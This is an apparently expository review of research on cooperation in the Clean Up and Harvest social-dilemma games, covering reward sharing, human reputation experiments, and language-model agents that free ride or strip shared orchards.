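Other leading teams trained their agents but changed the rewards. Tess-v1 recorded which agents had cleaned in the last ten steps and gave them a small reward whenever anyone ate an apple. This gets around the delay that makes cleaning hard to learn. Because firing the cleaning beam earns nothing by itself, agents also learn to clean where it helps. MeltingTeam gave each agent the group's average reward plus a bonus for waste removed, and kept the bonus smaller than the reward for an apple so that agents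 wouldn't clean just for the bonus.

Some of this was cooperation among teammates at the expense of strangers. The appendix describes a scenario in which bots start cleaning once an agent under test does. The agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned just enough to get the bots to start, and then only ate. In the territory game, two agents eliminated the only bot and divided the land between them. Teams whose agents scored well often left the bots badly off, and the bots fared worst with teams that used hand-written rules.

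### What a high score measures

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the contest to see whether the top entries ranked high because of cooperative ability. The organizers had labeled each of the 51 scenarios with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For seven of these abilities, Tešić and colleagues estimated the probability θ that each entry had the ability. They also estimated a "base chance" ρ, the entry's chance of success when an ability was not required.

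The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. The number is θ if the scenario makes that demand and the base chance ρ if it doesn't. In a scenario with two demands, five of the seven numbers are ρ. Raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises their product from 0.59 to 0.77, so a slightly higher base chance can outweigh a weakness in some social ability.

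The high scorers had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries were more likely than some of the leaders to have the abilities for reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

The researchers recognize that a high base chance may reflect competent play, such as finding apples quickly and dodging the beam, so this result doesn't prove that the winners couldn't cooperate. They also had few scenarios for some demands, and they left several entries out of the ability profiles because the model predicted those entries' scores poorly. The analysis pools all four games, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds in Clean Up.

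The contest shows how researchers use these games in cooperative AI, a field that aims to build systems that help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many kinds of companions. In Cleanup and Harvest, researchers can count the waste cleaned or the apples left unpicked, and can swap in companions that free ride or reciprocate. But the contest scored agents only on how well they achieved their own goals. Judging whether they promoted social welfare also requires looking at what their companions earned, and Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests use several measures of welfare.

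### Faster games and new Schelling diagrams

Training in Melting Pot is slow because it runs on ordinary processors and learning takes many steps. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote Clean Up, the three versions of Commons Harvest and five other games to run on graphics chips, which can simulate thousands of copies at once. A single copy of the new Clean Up runs at about 1,100 steps per second, compared with 2,700 for the original, but 4,096 copies running together reach a total of about 610,000. Complete training runs, including both simulation and learning, were at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot on the same machine, and 50 to 140 times faster for Clean Up.

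Guo and colleagues also drew new Schelling diagrams. They took cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward, and defectors from groups in which each agent trained on its own reward. Hughes and colleagues had made their cooperators and defectors by restricting what agents could do.

All three versions of Harvest showed fear, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but by cooperating if all the others cooperated. In the open orchard, one defector was enough to hurt everyone badly, because it ate the last apple in each patch. The cooperators made this easier by leaving more apples uneaten. The closed map could withstand a single defector, which emptied one room and then had trouble finding its way into the other.

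Greed was a motive to defect in Clean Up, since an agent gained by defecting once enough others cooperated. Apples grew only when the group had at least three cooperators. In Melting Pot's version, two players cleaning at the same time are enough for the best growth rate. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the maps differ and trained cooperators may not spend all their time at the river.

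The Harvest diagrams make full cooperation look more stable than the 2018 diagrams did, in which an agent could almost always gain by defecting, but that depends on the kind of defector. Guo and colleagues tested agents that had learned to strip an orchard while playing with other selfish agents. An agent that took only slightly more than its share might still gain by defecting.

### How much reward to share

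Researchers had already tried several ways of giving agents a reason to take one another into account. In 2019 Tom Eccles and colleagues trained agents to match how nice their companions were, so that they would return cooperation. That same year, Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing what others did. In 2022 Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree to binding contracts that moved reward from one to another depending on their actions.

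Reward exchange, which Guo and colleagues took from Willis and colleagues, ties the agents' interests together directly. Each agent keeps a share s of every reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n players, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other players. If s is 1, each agent keeps everything. If s is 1/n, everyone receives the same, which is called a common reward. Guo and colleagues describe the settings in between by how much another player's apple counts compared with one's own. When it counts half as much and seven agents play, each agent keeps a quarter of an apple and gives an eighth to each of the other six.

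The table gives the mean return at each setting.

| Game | Individual reward | Others count ¼ | Others count ½ | Others count ¾ | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Full sharing is best in open Harvest, but in Clean Up it yields just over half as much as the middle setting. Results in Clean Up varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at the middle setting and 90 under full sharing, but the gap of 810 between the two settings is still large.

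The way each apple's reward is divided suggests why. Under common reward, a cleaner that picks nothing receives a seventh of the reward for every apple its work produces. Under half exchange it receives an eighth, so its reason to clean is almost as strong. But under half exchange an agent receives a quarter of the reward for an apple it eats itself, twice what it receives when another agent eats one. Under common reward the two amounts are the same, which raises Hughes and colleagues' 2018 objection that agents struggle to learn which of their actions were useful. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that this difficulty explains the Clean Up result, but they didn't test it separately.

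In the open orchard, agents have a reason to race for apples whenever they gain more from eating an apple themselves than from another agent eating it. This matters when an agent is next to the last apple in a patch and a rival is about to arrive. Under half exchange, the agent gets a quarter of an apple by eating it and an eighth by letting the rival have it, so it should eat first. Under common reward, it gains nothing by eating first, so it can leave the apple in case the rival does too. Walls weaken the incentive to race by keeping rivals away. In the Closed and Partnership maps, agents came within 5% of the best return when others' apples counted three quarters as much as their own.

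Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which the earlier experiments used to give agents different preferred ratios between their own reward and others' rewards. The method expresses the ratio as an angle, θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward), and penalizes an agent in proportion to the distance between this angle and a target. A target of 0° represents selfishness, 45° equal rewards, and 90° complete altruism.

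Equality was a poor target. At 45°, agents earned 51 in Clean Up and 68 in open Harvest, compared with 1,411 and 255 at 90°. This is probably because agents can be equal without being productive, for example by all stripping the orchard at the same speed.

In Harvest, altruistic agents earned 255, far below the 420 that agents earned under common reward. They left about 38 apples standing on the open map, compared with about 24 under common reward. Guo and colleagues observe that altruistic agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, which leaves many uneaten.

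## Human groups and language models as players

The 2018 study took its model of fairness from experiments with people but tested it only on artificial agents. DeepMind researchers later had people play Cleanup. McKee, Hughes and colleagues first reported the results in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). Hughes, Zhu and the rest of the same team, without McKee, discussed them again in a 2025 paper.

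### People in groups of five

The 120 participants, most of them in their early twenties, came from a psychology participant pool at University College London. They played in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 rounds of about two minutes, seven in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one. Half the groups started with each condition. Participants earned £15 plus half a penny per point.

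In the identifiable condition, each player had a different color, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other four players were all lavender, and participants saw only their own bar. Players could fine one another in both conditions.

The table gives averages per round for these groups and for groups of artificial agents that the researchers trained as a model of them.

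| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

(The returns of people and agents aren't comparable with each other, because the people's rounds had twice as many steps and their apples grew faster.)

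People cleaned about 18% more and earned 25% more when others could identify them. Every difference between conditions in the table is significant at p < 0.0001. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. For the human groups, it was 199.4 for cleaning, 89.4 for return and 29.4 for turn-taking.

Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable groups and earned 80% as much, so Hughes, Zhu and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. Participants did notice the difference, and their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous.

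The rounds also show that Cleanup gives people a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear. McKee and colleagues counted players who cleaned for at least 76 steps as cooperators and the rest as defectors. Cooperators averaged 372 apples when all five players cooperated, but a single defector among four cooperators averaged 466, so players could gain by free riding. They had no such reason to defect when nobody else cooperated, because a lone cooperator averaged 150 apples, while players in groups with no cooperators averaged 110.

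The last two rows of the table describe how a group divided the work. The turn-taking score is based on how many turns other players took between a player's consecutive entries into the river. It is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate. Territoriality is 0 if all players use the same part of the river and 1 if their areas don't overlap.

Both papers conclude that people coordinated by taking turns, but the turn-taking scores only weakly support this. Five players entering the river in random order would score about 0.59 on average, and the human groups were close to chance in both conditions. The small rise between conditions could also come from more players doing some of the cleaning, since four players entering in random order, with the fifth never entering, would score about 0.51. Human groups with higher turn-taking scores did earn more, but that fits either explanation.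 The agents scored 0.75, which is much clearer evidence of rotation.

### A motive for reputation

The researchers gave the agents an intrinsic reward for reputation. It has the same form as inequity aversion but compares cleaning instead of apples:

reputation reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. An agent's c fades by 3% per step and goes up by 1 whenever it cleans, so half the credit for a cleaning step is gone after about 23 steps. The researchers drew each agent's α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β from between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent one unit below the average loses 2.7 reward per step, nearly the value of three apples. An agent one unit above the average loses 0.18, which represents a milder dislike of being taken advantage of.

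Hughes, Zhu and colleagues relate this to competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to look more generous than their peers because a generous person is an attractive partner. The formula is closer to conformity, since it slightly penalizes an agent that outdoes the others. It penalizes nobody if nobody in the group cleans. The researchers therefore describe the motive as a nudge that helps a group discover cleaning during training. Trained agents received far more reward from the game than they lost in reputation penalties.

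The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. Each agent had its own network and trained with partners drawn at random from the others. The researchers then sorted each population into 24 groups of five. Agents in the anonymous condition received poorer information about how much the others had cleaned. The two papers report the same results but describe this limitation differently. McKee and colleagues write that agents received the information only for players within nine cells, while Hughes, Zhu and colleagues write that the researchers added noise to it.

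Like the human players, the agents cleaned more, earned more, took turns more and kept to separate territories less when they were identifiable. Most of these effects were much larger in the agents than in people. Return rose by 78% for the agents, compared with 25% for people.

Part of this match follows from the design. The agents computed their reputation penalty from information about others' cleaning, so degrading that information was likely to weaken their motive to clean. The formula did not require taking turns, so the rotation is a more interesting prediction, but it has the weakest support in the human data.

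Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents learn to rotate because rotation is easy to discover. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless another agent goes to the river, so the cleaner's return is a reliable cue for another agent to take over. Agents that move at random early in training almost never keep to five separate territories, so they rarely get a chance to learn that this would work.

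### Amounts and identities

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier models of cooperation in Cleanup would not predict the effect of anonymity. Agents with inequity aversion, or with a preferred ratio between their own and others' rewards, respond to how rewards are distributed, not to who receives them. Agents that match their companions' niceness need to know only how nice the others are. The researchers also see no role for identity in rewards for social influence or in binding contracts. They don't report training any of these agents under anonymity.

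The same argument applies to their own formula, which uses only the group's average. An agent that knew the average but couldn't tell its companions apart would compute the same penalty. Anonymity therefore reduces cooperation in the model only because it hides how much the others clean.

The experiment with people can't separate the effect of the colors from that of the bars, because both changed together. Participants may have cleaned more because they could recognize one another, or because the screen constantly showed how their cleaning compared with everyone else's. In the questionnaire, 94% said they had paid attention to the five bars. Rounds with distinct colors but no bars for the other players would help show which change mattered.

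Another limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the agents are told what counts as a contribution. Each agent receives a running measure of cleaning, so it doesn't have to work out that the group needs cleaning or develop a norm in favor of it. The human players got the same hint from the bars.

### Language models and hidden rules

Language models don't have to learn these games from random actions, because researchers can explain the rules to them in words. Manuel Mosquera and colleagues evaluated language-model agents in Melting Pot, and Giorgio Piatti and colleagues found that groups of language models often depleted a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) cites both studies and introduces a benchmark that builds on SocialJax. The benchmark hides some of the rules, so the models have to figure out how the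 game works while also dealing with other players.

In its version of Cleanup, waste comes in five colors and three shades. Agents must lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it. They make tools by picking up two parts in order, and only seven of the sixteen possible pairs do anything. In its version of Harvest, apples also come in five colors and pass through three stages of ripeness. Color and stage determine how many points an apple is worth and how fast its site regrows. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules.

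The instructions do explain the dilemmas to the models. They state that cleaning helps everyone, that a patch eaten bare never grows back, and that only the apples an agent eats itself count toward its score.

Guo, Fang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and five open models. Each team had five copies of one model and played three episodes of each game, each with a different random seed. An episode had five trials of up to 400 steps, all on the same map with the same hidden rules. At every step, each agent received a text description of the cells around it and replied with one action. Agents could not talk to one another, but each kept private notes and condensed them into a short list of lessons after each trial.

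### Fewer agents at the river

Guo, Fang and colleagues used the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², to measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste cleared. In a team of five, it is 5 when everyone cleans equally and 1 when one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each, it is 2.5.

This number fell over the five trials for nearly every model. The drop could reflect free riding or useful specialization, so the researchers also looked at total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and their returns did not fall, which suggests a division of labor. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free riding. Only the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, spread the work more widely over time, as it slowly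 learned the tools.

The agents' notes show how free riding developed. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without entering the river and concluded that concentrating on the orchard had worked well. A teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. Each agent saw only its own score, so the first could easily credit its harvest to its own choices and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

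Each language model agent was identified by a letter, and the others could record whether they had seen it cleaning. Participants in the human experiment had similar information, and their groups' returns showed no significant change between the first and last rounds of either condition. But the language models were not told to care about their reputation, and they could not punish free riders in their version of Cleanup.

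### No team saved the orchard

In Harvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Most teams stripped the orchard early and did not improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest, particularly in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents wrote that restraint was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway, although the other agents were copies of the same model.

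Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. Much of this lead came from picking apples when they were worth the most. Claude Opus 5.5 picked 72% of its apples at that stage, while the others picked between 35% and 52%, even though most models had information about a similar share of the payoffs. Its teams picked only slightly more apples, about 16 per agent compared with about 14 for the rest, as calculated by dividing each model's return by its points per apple.

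This makes the orchard's lifetime hard to interpret as a measure of cooperation. An agent that waits for an apple to become more valuable also leaves it on the tree longer, where it helps nearby apples regrow. A selfish player who understood the payoffs would sometimes wait too, even though waiting looks like restraint for the sake of the group.

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo, Fang and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

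In Harvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped limiting its harvest. After the fourth trial, its agent wrote about a patch that two rivals kept stripping: "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team emptied the orchard about as fast as the weaker models had on their own, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned no more than its teammates.

Schelling diagrams of the two games suggest that differing incentives could explain why Claude Opus 5.5 seemed generous in one and selfish in the other. The researchers instructed copies of GPT-6 Luna to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. In Harvest, the selfish agents earned more no matter how many others cooperated. In Cleanup, as in the human experiment, a lone cooperator earned more than a defector did when everyone defected. A selfish player may therefore clean if it expects no one else to, but it has no such reason to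 spare apples. Because Claude Opus 5.5 had some help cleaning the river, it might still have earned more by cleaning less, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have.

With only three seeds per game, an unusual map or set of rules could strongly affect the averages. The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning, including none for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the ranking partly reflects these settings. The ban on communication also matters, because talking helped people in Ostrom's experiments stop overharvesting. A team can score badly either because its agents haven't worked out how to use the tools or because they choose not to clean, so returns alone are a poor guide to cooperation.

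### One program for every player

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to play Cleanup instead of choosing each move. The program can see the whole map and controls all ten players. It receives each player's number, so it can give different players different jobs. Firing the cleaning beam costs 1 reward in this version. The language model revises its program three times, each time after receiving the results of a test.

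The models saw either the average reward per player alone or that reward along with the four group measures from the 2017 orchard study. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro earned a total of 1.79 per step with reward alone and 2.75 with the additional measures. Those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.14 to 1.37. Gallego explains that a model can't tell from reward alone whether a team has too few cleaners or too many, since both earn little. It can tell from the other measures, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. Models given these measures wrote programs that sent more players to the river as waste built up, while models given only the reward wrote programs with fixed roles.

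In a follow-up paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, edit the instructions, feedback and tools that the program-writing model received. The second model aimed to maximize either total reward or the return of the worst-off player. The table gives the average of two runs for each combination.

| Program written by | Goal | Total reward per step | Equality | Return of worst-off player |
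|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off player | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

For Gemini, fairness barely reduced total reward. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced an explicit way of sharing the work in all four runs that aimed to help the worst-off player, and in none of the four that aimed for total reward. In three of those runs, the program rotated cleaning duty using the clock and each player's number. In the fourth, all players switched together between cleaning and picking, depending on the amount of waste.

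These scores are very weak evidence about free riding, because one program runs every player. Gallego acknowledges that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. In the runs that aimed for total reward, some players cleaned so much that they finished with about −200, while the team did very well. A player free to choose its own program would have a strong incentive to stop cleaning the river, and the rest of the team would then need some way to respond. Gallego leaves the study of teams whose players run different programs to future work.
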